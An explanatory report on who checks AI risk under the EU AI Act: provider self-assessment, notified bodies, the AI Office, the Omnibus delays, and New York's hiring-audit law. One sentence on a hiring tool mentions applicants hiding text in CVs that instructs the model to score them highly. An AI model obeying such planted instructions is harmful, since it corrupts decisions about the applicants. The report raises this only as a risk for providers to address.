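# Who checks frontier AI risk under the EU AI Act: self-assessment, notified bodies and the AI Office

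## How the AI Act divides AI products and decides who checks them

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start to apply in stages. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of member states' ministers amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July. Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, which is the company or body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

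Most AI products face no check under the Act. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. At the highest level, nine practices, including social scoring, are illegal. Providers of high-risk systems must meet detailed safety duties and put each system through a conformity assessment before selling it. Limited-risk systems are subject to little more than disclosure duties, and minimal-risk systems are subject to none.

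The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Google's Gemini. Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. As a result, high-risk systems follow the procedures of European product-safety law, while the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties and their providers never receive a certificate.

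### The product-safety model

The Commission modelled the high-risk rules on the New Legislative Framework, a template the EU adopted in 2008 and has used for laws on toys, lifts, radio equipment and many other goods. Laws of this kind set only essential requirements. For high-risk AI, these include risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, but the Act does not specify how accurate a system must be or how a provider should measure accuracy.

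Standards supply that detail. The Commission asks one of the recognised European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows this harmonised standard is then presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The Commission described these steps in a reply to the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration. A provider may choose not to follow the standard but must then show compliance another way.

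The next step is the conformity assessment, which EU law defines as demonstrating whether a product, process, service, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. The 2008 template offers eight procedures for it, called modules and lettered A to H. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, explain that the modules set out what the manufacturer must do and how far an outside body takes part. In the lightest module, the manufacturer does everything alone. The AI Act's equivalent is self-assessment, or internal control, under Annex VI.

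Under the heavier procedure in Annex VII, a notified body examines the technical documentation and the provider's quality management system, meaning its written procedures for design, testing, risk management and monitoring. A notified body is an independent organisation, usually a private company, that a member state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments and has "notified" to the Commission. Each member state also has one national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that accredits assessors, meaning it attests that they are competent and impartial for a given task.

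After a successful assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark, and the product can circulate throughout the EU. Ordinarily, no public authority has examined the product by this point. Market surveillance authorities check products already on sale and order a fix or a withdrawal if they find fault. The CE mark is therefore the provider's own statement, and its reliability depends heavily on who did the assessment and against what standard.

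### Two routes to high-risk status

An AI system can be classed as high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The Act exempts systems in these areas that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or improve work that a human has already finished. The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning, which the national authorities can ask to see, and it must still register the system in an EU database. Systems that profile individuals cannot be exempted.

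The other route runs through Annex I, a list of existing EU product laws. It applies only when the AI is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law already requires a third-party assessment. Legislators chose this arrangement so that manufacturers would not have to go through two parallel procedures for one product.

Whether the AI in a product counts as high-risk depends on a classification that other lawmakers drew up for other hazards. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at the German Accreditation Body, argue that this borrowed test fails to take adequate account of risks specific to AI. Their criticism seems right as far as it goes. Two products could contain much the same neural network and only one count as high-risk, because the law covering that product requires an outside assessor and the law covering the other does not.

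The Omnibus, which postdates their analysis, kept this test but narrowed what it covers. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, reproduces the new wording. Software used solely for convenience, performance optimisation or non-safety quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The legislators also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already included cars and aircraft. The Act's own conformity assessment does not apply to Section B products. Instead, the sector's law has to incorporate the AI requirements, and the Commission must arrange this for machinery in time for August 2028.

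### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Act distinguishes a model, which is the trained network, from a system, which is a usable product containing a model, such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool. A general-purpose model, in the definition reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The heavier duties apply only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are the nearest legal counterpart to what the industry calls frontier models.

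Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services that others build on the model.

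The definition covers catastrophic risk as well as many less serious risks. Catastrophic risk means very large and possibly irreversible harm from, for example, mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI.

Because capability is hard to measure, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs), or steps of arithmetic. The Commission can still designate a model below this threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider of a model above it can contest the classification by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

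The European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, keeps the 10^25 figure unchanged after the Omnibus. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls it an initial threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with benchmarks of capability. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 but put off work on the systemic-risk criteria. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months.

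The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the best models of the day, but the compute threshold for presuming that a model has them is a fixed number. As training runs grow, the presumption covers more and more models that are far from the frontier. This errs on the side of caution, but it also gives the same supervisor more models to watch.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models and some of the AI systems built on them. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk themselves. They can use the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties. An organisation outside the developer, called an external evaluator, may test the model or review the developer's risk assessment, but it does not license the model in the way that a notified body certifies a product.

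The Code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. The Commission presents it as a comparable practical tool, but the European Parliament Research Service points out that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

### Four examples

A tool that sorts job applicants' CVs falls under the employment heading of Annex III. For every heading except biometrics, the provider must use self-assessment, without a notified body, so the company that sells the CV tool is the only one to check it before sale.

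Facial recognition that identifies people in a crowd at a distance falls under biometrics, the only Annex III category in which notified bodies have a role. A provider may choose self-assessment if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the "common specifications" that the Commission can issue in their place. Otherwise, it must go to a notified body. That choice is theoretical for now, because the only harmonised standard cited so far in the Official Journal covers quality management systems.

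An AI-based medical device falls under the Annex I route. For example, if medical-device law requires a notified body to assess software that guides a surgical robot, the manufacturer follows the medical-device procedure, and the assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements. A simpler device that its maker may certify alone under medical-device law is not high-risk by this route.

A stand-alone frontier model, offered to other companies for use in their products, belongs to neither annex. Its developer assesses the risks and can release it without approval from an outside body.

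| Product | Who checks it before sale | Who can act afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool | The provider | National market surveillance authority* |
| Face-recognition system | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | National market surveillance authority* |
| AI-based medical device that needs third-party assessment | A notified body | National market surveillance authority |
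| Stand-alone frontier model | The provider | AI Office |

*The AI Office takes over, with some exceptions, if the same company or group made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

Both tracks can apply to a single product. If a recruitment firm builds its CV tool on another company's frontier model, the firm assesses the tool and the developer assesses the model, under different rules and supervisors. The amended Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply. How well the firm can assess its tool will depend a good deal on that agreement.

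### The timetable and the reasons for delay

As amended, the main dates are these:

- 2 August 2025: the duties of general-purpose model providers began to apply.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission gained the power to enforce them.
- 2 December 2027: the duties for Annex III systems begin.
- 2 August 2028: the duties for Annex I systems begin.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for Annex III and from August 2027 to August 2028 for Annex I. For now, only the track without certificates is in operation, and no provider has to put a high-risk system through the Act's conformity assessment yet.

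The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reasons for postponing the rules in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the law. Recital 2 says that standards were prepared late and that governance and conformity assessment frameworks were set up late in the member states, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Recital 40 adds that guidance and national authorities were missing. The legislators argue that these gaps jeopardised the effective start of the rules and threatened to raise costs so much that the original date was no longer justified. They maintain that the level of protection stays the same.

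The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025. The standards bodies missed both dates. The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, appeared only in July 2026, when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it. It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The others were still in development that month.

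Some providers could still comply despite the lack of harmonised standards. The maker of a CV tool can assess its own product without them, though at greater expense and with less legal certainty. A face-recognition provider was worse off, because without standards it needs a notified body, and a member state that has not set up its framework cannot appoint one.

The duties will apply on the new dates whether or not the remaining standards are ready. Recital 40 only urges the Commission to have the supporting measures in place in time. In October 2026 the Commission also proposed reforms to speed up European standard-setting in general, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

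Even after the duties begin, they will not apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly. Recital 39 extends this exemption to new units of the same type and model. A company that sells one unit of a CV tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that version without an assessment. Systems intended for use by public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

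## Self-assessment by providers of high-risk systems

Internal control, the Act's term for self-assessment, is a conformity assessment that the provider carries out alone and under its own responsibility. Article 43(2) requires it for points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which cover every area on the list except biometrics. The provider of an exam-grading or credit-scoring system, for example, must use internal control. It may hire an outside reviewer, but the reviewer's opinion does not count as a notified body's certificate. Biometrics providers may also use internal control if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications.

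Some of the product laws listed in Annex I also let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it applies harmonised standards. The amended Article 43(3), set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps this option for products that contain high-risk AI. However, the manufacturer must also have applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. No manufacturer can meet that condition until the missing standards are available or the Commission issues common specifications in their place.

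### The three checks in Annex VI

The procedure is short. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* gives it in four points, and the first only introduces the other three.

The provider first verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, which lists thirteen aspects that the written policies must cover. These aspects include design control, testing, data management, risk management, the reporting of serious incidents and the responsibilities of managers and staff. A small company may implement the system on a smaller scale than a large one. The Act originally offered microenterprises a simplified version of the duty, and the Omnibus extended it to all small and medium-sized enterprises (recital 28 of the amending regulation).

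Next, the provider examines its technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk AI in Articles 8 to 15. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), describes how to do this in a non-binding guide for companies. The provider collects all the documentation and checks that it covers each requirement. It then assesses the system using methods suited to each requirement, from reading documents to running trials, and records what it did.

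Finally, the provider verifies that its design and development process, and its arrangements for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation. AESIA advises companies to give this task to suitably qualified staff who know the system. But Annex VI requires no qualifications and allows the engineers who built a system to assess it.

Once the provider has completed the three checks, AESIA considers the assessment passed. The provider does not submit a report or wait for a reply. It draws up the EU declaration of conformity, in which it states that the system meets the requirements and takes responsibility for that statement. It then affixes the CE mark, in digital form if it supplies the system digitally. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark, so a mark without a number means that the provider did the assessment alone.

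Before sale, the provider also registers itself and the system in the EU database. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control systems go into a non-public section, and providers register critical infrastructure systems nationally instead. The provider must keep the documentation and the declaration for ten years and give them to an authority that makes a reasoned request.

A system must go through the procedure again after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider described in advance do not require a new assessment.

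### What the provider must assess

The provider's examination of risk follows Article 9. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and Article 9 concerns harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must run a continuous process throughout the system's life, with four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the system can pose when customers use it for its intended purpose.
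2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge from that use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any other risks that appear in the data collected after sale.
4. Adopt measures against the risks identified in the first step.

The fourth step is oddly narrow because it leaves out risks from misuse. Article 9(5) partly makes up for this by requiring the provider to eliminate or reduce, as far as technically feasible, the risks it has identified and evaluated across the whole process.

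The scope of the provider's examination depends on two definitions. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The provider therefore has a large say in the scope of its own examination, but it cannot narrow that scope through the instructions alone because its sales materials also count.

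Article 9(3) further limits the task to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by giving users adequate technical information. The risk that remains after the provider has taken its measures must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act contains no scale of acceptability, and under internal control the provider makes the judgement.

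The provider must test the system before sale, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has defined beforehand. This offers some protection against picking a flattering measure after seeing the results. But the provider still chooses the metrics and thresholds, which only have to suit the system's intended purpose.

### A hiring tool built on a frontier model

A company might sell employers software that reads CVs, scores each applicant against the job description and produces a ranked list. To build it, the company pays for access to another firm's frontier model and adds its own instructions, database and interface. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) concludes that the hiring systems it examined would probably count as high-risk under the Act, and this company's software very likely would too.

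The company would start with the risks of ordinary use. The model might rank women, older people or applicants with foreign names below equally qualified competitors. It might overlook a qualification, invent one, or penalise a career gap caused by illness. The company would then turn to misuse. A busy recruiter might reject everyone below a certain score without opening their CVs, or an employer might use the tool to decide on promotions. Applicants might hide text in a CV instructing the model to give it a high score, a security problem the Act also requires the company to address.

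The company needs a metric to test for discrimination, and one common choice is the impact ratio. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* describes it as each group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. A ratio below 0.80 is a conventional warning sign.

The result can depend heavily on how the company groups the data. Suppose the tool shortlists 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women for engineering jobs, and 20 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for nursing jobs. The ratio is 0.5 in each occupation, far below the threshold. If the company merges the data, the tool has shortlisted 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, and the ratio is 1.0.

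*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* found that official guidance for New York City's law on hiring algorithms appears to instruct auditors to merge data across positions and even across employers. A company that merged data this way in its Annex VI self-assessment might well be using an unsuitable metric, and the tool could go on sale without anyone outside the company noticing.

The company depends on the model's developer for information about the model. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. The company can ask for more in the written agreement that Article 25 requires, if it has the bargaining power.

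If the same model could give expert help with making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, the company's assessment would probably not reveal this. The Act ties testing to the intended purpose, so the company would test the tool on CVs and job descriptions. Nobody would reasonably foresee a recruiter asking for help with a pathogen, at least if the tool accepts only job applications.

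A tool with an open chat window is a harder case because people ask chatbots unrelated questions. A careful provider would block those questions, which would reduce the risk from this tool but leave the model just as capable in every other product built on it. The hiring company cannot remove an ability from another firm's model by redesigning its own software, so under Article 9(3) its assessment does not cover the model's wider dangers.

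The legislators made the model's developer responsible for assessing its dangerous capabilities, under separate rules. This is sensible because a recruitment firm is poorly placed to test a model for biological weapons knowledge. However, it means the CE mark on a hiring tool is no evidence about the dangerous capabilities of the model inside.

The boundary is less clear for tools that act on their own. If the software can send emails and change personnel records, unwanted actions by the model are a risk of its intended use, and the company must consider them. But a test on a few hundred applications may miss behaviour that is rare or occurs only in unusual circumstances.

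The developer will also eventually replace the model with a newer version, and the hiring company will have to decide whether this is a substantial modification. The recitals reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment* give a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. A new model seems at least as significant. A company that planned for model updates in its first assessment could still argue that it does not need a second one.

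### Deciding that a listed system is not high-risk

A provider can avoid the whole procedure if it concludes that its system poses no significant risk, even though the system's use appears in Annex III. Article 6(3) allows this where the provider intends the system to do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a human has already completed;
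- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

The CV-ranking tool would not qualify, because it profiles people. A program that only converts CVs into a common format probably would. Many products are harder to classify. A vendor might call CV-summarising software preparatory, although a recruiter with 500 applications may decide largely from the summaries.

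A mistake here has wider consequences than a careless Annex VI assessment, because the system then also escapes the duties on risk management, testing and human oversight. Apart from the duties to document and register, the main safeguard is that a market surveillance authority can overrule the provider.

The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have dropped the registration duty for these systems. The EU's data protection bodies objected that this would undermine accountability and public trust, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. Parliament and the Council then kept the duty in a simplified form, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reported. Experience in New York suggests that they were right to keep it.

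### Evidence from New York City

New York's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, applies to automated tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for race and gender bias. The employer must also publish the results and post a notice for applicants. In practice, the employer decides whether its tool is covered.

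Researchers from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports studied employers' compliance with the law, according to Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals*. Their paper, *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), reports that 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

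These figures are not compliance rates, because some of the other employers may have used no automated tool, used one they considered outside the law, or broken the law. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Published audits remained scarce after their study. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every public audit under the law and had found 44 by early November 2024.

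In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department responsible had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI, the Comptroller's office said in a summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

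AI Audits USA reports second-hand that the department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. This makes it harder to believe that the missing documents all had innocent explanations, although the instances were only potential non-compliance and 32 companies is a small group.

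The comparison with the EU has limits. Local Law 144 regulates employers who use a tool, whereas the duties discussed here fall on the company that sells it. New York also requires an independent audit once an employer accepts that it is covered, so its experience is relevant to Article 6(3) but tells us little about how honestly firms would carry out Annex VI checks. European providers have less freedom to decide that they are exempt, because of the profiling rule and the duty to document and register an exemption.

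Registration gives European authorities a list of companies that have judged themselves exempt, which New York's inspectors lacked. It does not expose a provider that ignores the Act altogether. An inspector searching the database cannot tell that provider from one whose product falls outside Annex III, because neither appears in it.

### The dispute over self-assessment

In recital 125, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the legislators explained why they limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". They cited the current experience of professional certifiers and the different nature of the risks, though they accepted that the complexity and risks of high-risk AI call for a procedure involving notified bodies. Certifiers who have always worked on lifts and pressure vessels may know little about discrimination in hiring. An assessor without the right skills would add expense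 and might give buyers false confidence.

This is a respectable argument for delay, but it is no reason to think that providers will assess themselves well. The argument should also weaken as assessors gain experience.

Using a notified body also costs money and takes time, which burdens small companies most. The legislators therefore required notified bodies to reduce their fees for small providers, a rule that AESIA includes in its guide. A provider also knows its own data and code better than an outside assessor could, and it can begin an assessment while the design is still easy to change.

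Defenders of self-assessment can also point out that providers remain accountable after sale. Market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and the system's logs. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The CE mark is no defence against a product liability claim, as Jacobs and colleagues note, so a company that assesses its product carelessly may later have to pay for the damage it causes.

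These threats work better in some cases than in others. An authority first has to find the faulty system, which New York's inspectors struggled to do, and a victim has to know that the system caused the harm. Someone injured by a machine usually knows what happened, but a rejected job applicant rarely learns how the software ranked them. EU product liability law mainly compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, so the applicant would ordinarily have to rely on discrimination law.

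Critics have objected to self-assessment since the Commission's draft. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that many high-risk systems would need only their provider's own assessment. In *The European Union's AI Act: Beyond Motherhood and Apple Pie?* (2024), Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung doubt that methods designed for product safety can protect fundamental rights.

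Their doubt is easy to understand in the case of the hiring tool. A toy manufacturer can measure whether a fabric burns too fast, but deciding whether a tool's disadvantage to older applicants is acceptable is partly a legal and moral judgment. Annex VI lets the company that wants to sell the tool make that judgment first.

Under Annex VII, a notified body periodically audits the provider's quality management system, whereas Annex VI requires the provider to check that system and its monitoring arrangements only once. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single inspection is inconclusive for AI systems that keep learning or whose workings are opaque. A system can become more biased over time through feedback from its users, and it takes time to see whether a company follows its written procedures.

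The provider's duties continue after sale. Article 9 requires the provider to update the risk assessment regularly, and the provider must also keep monitoring the system. The text of Annex VI contains no later check that this happens. Jacobs and colleagues work for a body that accredits assessors and might gain from wider use of them, but their reading of Annex VI is correct.

Nobody yet knows how well providers will assess themselves. The duties for Annex III systems begin only in December 2027, so there is no body of completed assessments to study.

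### The power to require outside assessment

Under Article 43(6), the Commission can subject systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III to all or part of the notified-body procedure without a new law. It would do this by adopting a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. For example, it could require outside audits of quality management systems for hiring tools but let providers assess the technical documentation themselves. This power covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, so it does not extend to frontier models.

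The Commission must first consider how effective internal control has been at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This will be hard to establish because most of the evidence will be in companies' own files, which authorities see only on request.

The Commission must also consider whether notified bodies have adequate capacity and resources. This is a reasonable precaution, because requiring providers to use assessors who do not exist would keep products off the market. But it could make self-assessment permanent. Certification companies have little reason to hire specialists in recruitment software or credit scoring while no provider in those fields needs a certificate, and the lack of specialists gives the Commission grounds to leave the rules as they are.

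## Notified bodies: what they check, who appoints them and how many there are

A notified body is paid to assess other companies' products, but it may assess high-risk AI only after a member state has approved it. Three of the larger firms, BSI, DEKRA and DNV, appear on the *Member list on August 4th, 2026* (2026) of Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices. Its members are obvious candidates to assess high-risk AI because notified bodies already certify medical products that contain AI.

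### How an organisation becomes a notified body

Every member state needs at least one notifying authority, a public body that examines applicants, appoints the suitable ones as notified bodies and monitors them afterwards. A state may leave the examination and monitoring to its national accreditation body, and it may divide the job by sector. *Notification*, a page from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that the authorities that already appoint assessors for products such as radio equipment and medical devices will also appoint them for the AI in those products, unless the legislature decides otherwise.

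An applicant normally obtains accreditation first. The national accreditation body checks the applicant against one of several technical standards for assessors. For Annex VII, the European association of accreditation bodies prefers EN ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organisations that certify products, processes and services. Jacobs and colleagues explain that the association chose it because an Annex VII assessor must examine a product's technical documentation as well as the company's management. An organisation accredited only under EN ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for auditors of management systems, has not shown that it can judge a technical system.

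The preference is not binding, and the preferred standard is not specific to AI. It is also preferred for most of the procedures in the product laws of Annex I, so a certifier of gas appliances may hold it too. The activity that the accreditation covers and how thoroughly the accreditation body checks the applicant's knowledge of AI matter more.

Accreditation is also optional. Under *Article 29*, an applicant without an accreditation certificate can send the notifying authority documentary evidence that it meets the requirements. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. According to Springlex's *Article 30 Notification procedure* (2024), the notification must include the body's activities, the assessment procedures it will use, the types of AI system it will cover and the proof of its competence. The Commission and the other member states then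 have two weeks to object if the body is accredited and two months if it is not. If nobody objects, the body can start work.

### What a notified body must know

Article 31 requires a notified body to have the "requisite competence in the specific field" to carry out its tasks. It must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI systems, of data and data computing, and of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It may subcontract work if the provider agrees, but it needs enough expertise of its own to evaluate what the subcontractor did.

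The article also covers cybersecurity, liability insurance, confidentiality and independence from the provider. Independence has been a sensitive subject since a French maker of breast implants deceived the notified body that audited it.

Article 31 sets no minimum number of staff and names no qualification. The notifying authority decides how many people are "sufficient" and what experience counts, so standards could differ between countries. A list of Commission guidelines published on IPEX, an information exchange for the EU's parliaments, includes some on the competences of notified bodies and how states should designate them.

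The industry would like such guidance to be light. Team-NB told the Commission in 2025 that its members would need extensive staff if the qualification requirements became unnecessarily detailed (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). Detailed rules would cost money, but without them a notifying authority that knows little about AI could appoint an assessor that also lacks expertise.

### The Annex VII procedure step by step

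*Annex VII* of the AI Act requires a provider to submit two applications to a notified body, one for its quality management system and one for the AI system itself. For example, a company that sells face-recognition software to stadiums would have to submit both if it had no complete set of harmonised standards to follow.

The company chooses a notified body and first asks it to approve the quality management system. The company sends its written policies, a list of the AI systems they cover and the technical documentation for each. It also declares that it has not filed the same application with another notified body, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor. The notified body decides whether the policies satisfy Article 17 and gives reasons. If the company later wants to change the approved policies or add a system to the list, it must tell the notified body, which decides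 whether a reassessment is necessary.

In the second application, the company submits the product's technical documentation. The notified body examines it and, where relevant and necessary, gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, which can be remote. For example, an assessor could find that the training photographs include few elderly people, and then check the test results for errors on elderly faces.

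If the documents leave doubts, the notified body can require the company to provide more evidence or run more tests. If it is not satisfied with the company's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can therefore approve a system without running it if it finds the company's results convincing.

The notified body can obtain the trained model and its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, only if it needs them to assess conformity, all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it has made a reasoned request. Intellectual property and trade secret law still apply. Treating model access as a last resort is defensible for face recognition, since an assessor can learn a great deal by feeding in photographs and counting mistakes. It is less suitable for a system whose faults show up only in rare conditions that a tester would not think to try.

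The rule is also awkward for products built on another company's model, because a provider that rents access to a frontier model does not have the parameters to hand over. The notified body would presumably depend on whatever technical access the provider obtained in its written agreement with the developer.

If the system conforms, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". The certificate is valid for up to four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems, and the provider needs a reassessment to renew it. If the system does not conform, the notified body must refuse the certificate and explain why in detail. If the training data are at fault, the provider must retrain the system before reapplying.

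After certification, the notified body periodically audits the provider to check that it follows its approved policies. Annex VII sets no interval for these audits. The notified body can also enter the premises where the provider designs and tests its systems, and may retest certified systems at its discretion.

The provider must also report any change that could affect compliance or the system's intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether to start a new assessment or add a supplement to the certificate. This is an advantage over self-assessment, in which the provider alone decides whether a change requires a new assessment.

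### A narrow mandate

Within Annex III, notified bodies assess only biometric systems, meaning those that identify people at a distance (such as a stadium's face-recognition software), sort them into categories by their physical features or recognise their emotions. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority assesses it instead of a private notified body.

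Certifiers also have little reason to invest in biometrics, because providers can assess their own systems once complete standards are available to apply. A certifier that has hired face recognition specialists may then lose much of the work.

The Annex I route looks more stable. Eleven product laws remain in Section A after the Omnibus moved machinery out of it. They cover toys, recreational craft, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood). But the legislators narrowed this route too, by excluding products that need outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with other radio signals.

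Medical-device law normally requires a notified body to check software that informs diagnosis or treatment when a wrong decision could kill the patient, but it exempts most custom-made devices. Because the AI Act borrows that law's test, AI in the exempt devices does not count as high-risk, and neither the outside assessment nor the Act's duties on data, testing and human oversight apply. Jacobs and colleagues think the legislators probably did not intend this and call for an urgent correction. Their reading seems sound, and the Omnibus did not add a rule to cover these devices.

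### How Annex XIV sorts expertise

The Omnibus added Annex XIV, a list of codes for types of AI system, to the Act. An organisation applying for designation as an assessor must use these codes to specify which types it wants to assess. The notifying authority uses the same list when it notifies the Commission. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, contains 22 codes.

| Codes | What they cover |
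|---|---|
| AIP 0102 to 0112 | AI in products, with one code for each of the eleven laws in Section A of Annex I |
| AIB 0201 to 0203 | Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation, emotion recognition |
| AIH 0101 | Symbolic AI, expert systems, search and optimisation |
| AIH 0201 to 0205 | Machine learning on structured data, on signals and audio, on text, or on images and video; systems that learn from their environment |
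| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models |
| AIH 0401 | Other emerging technologies, including agentic AI |

A certifier that wants to assess a diagnostic chatbot built on a frontier model would presumably apply for two codes, AIP 0111 (medical devices) and AIH 0301. This is a sensible way to match assessors with products, because someone who understands pacemakers may know nothing about neural networks, and the reverse is at least as likely.

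The codes are most detailed for the oldest technology. Conventional machine learning has five codes, divided mostly by the kind of data, while all generative AI shares one. An organisation that has only assessed a program for producing synthetic images could therefore hold the same code as one that studies the most capable models.

Agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on their own, is harder to classify. Annex XIV mentions it under AIH 0401, a code for technologies "not covered by other codes", but most of today's agents run on general-purpose models, which AIH 0301 covers. A notifying authority could reasonably put such an agent under either code or ask for both, and two authorities might well choose differently.

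No code on the list refers to a catastrophic hazard such as biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks or loss of human control over AI. The drafters had good reason to leave these out, because notified bodies assess products and the Act deals with the dangers of the underlying models elsewhere. But an authority can therefore work through the whole list without finding out whether an applicant employs anyone who could recognise such a hazard.

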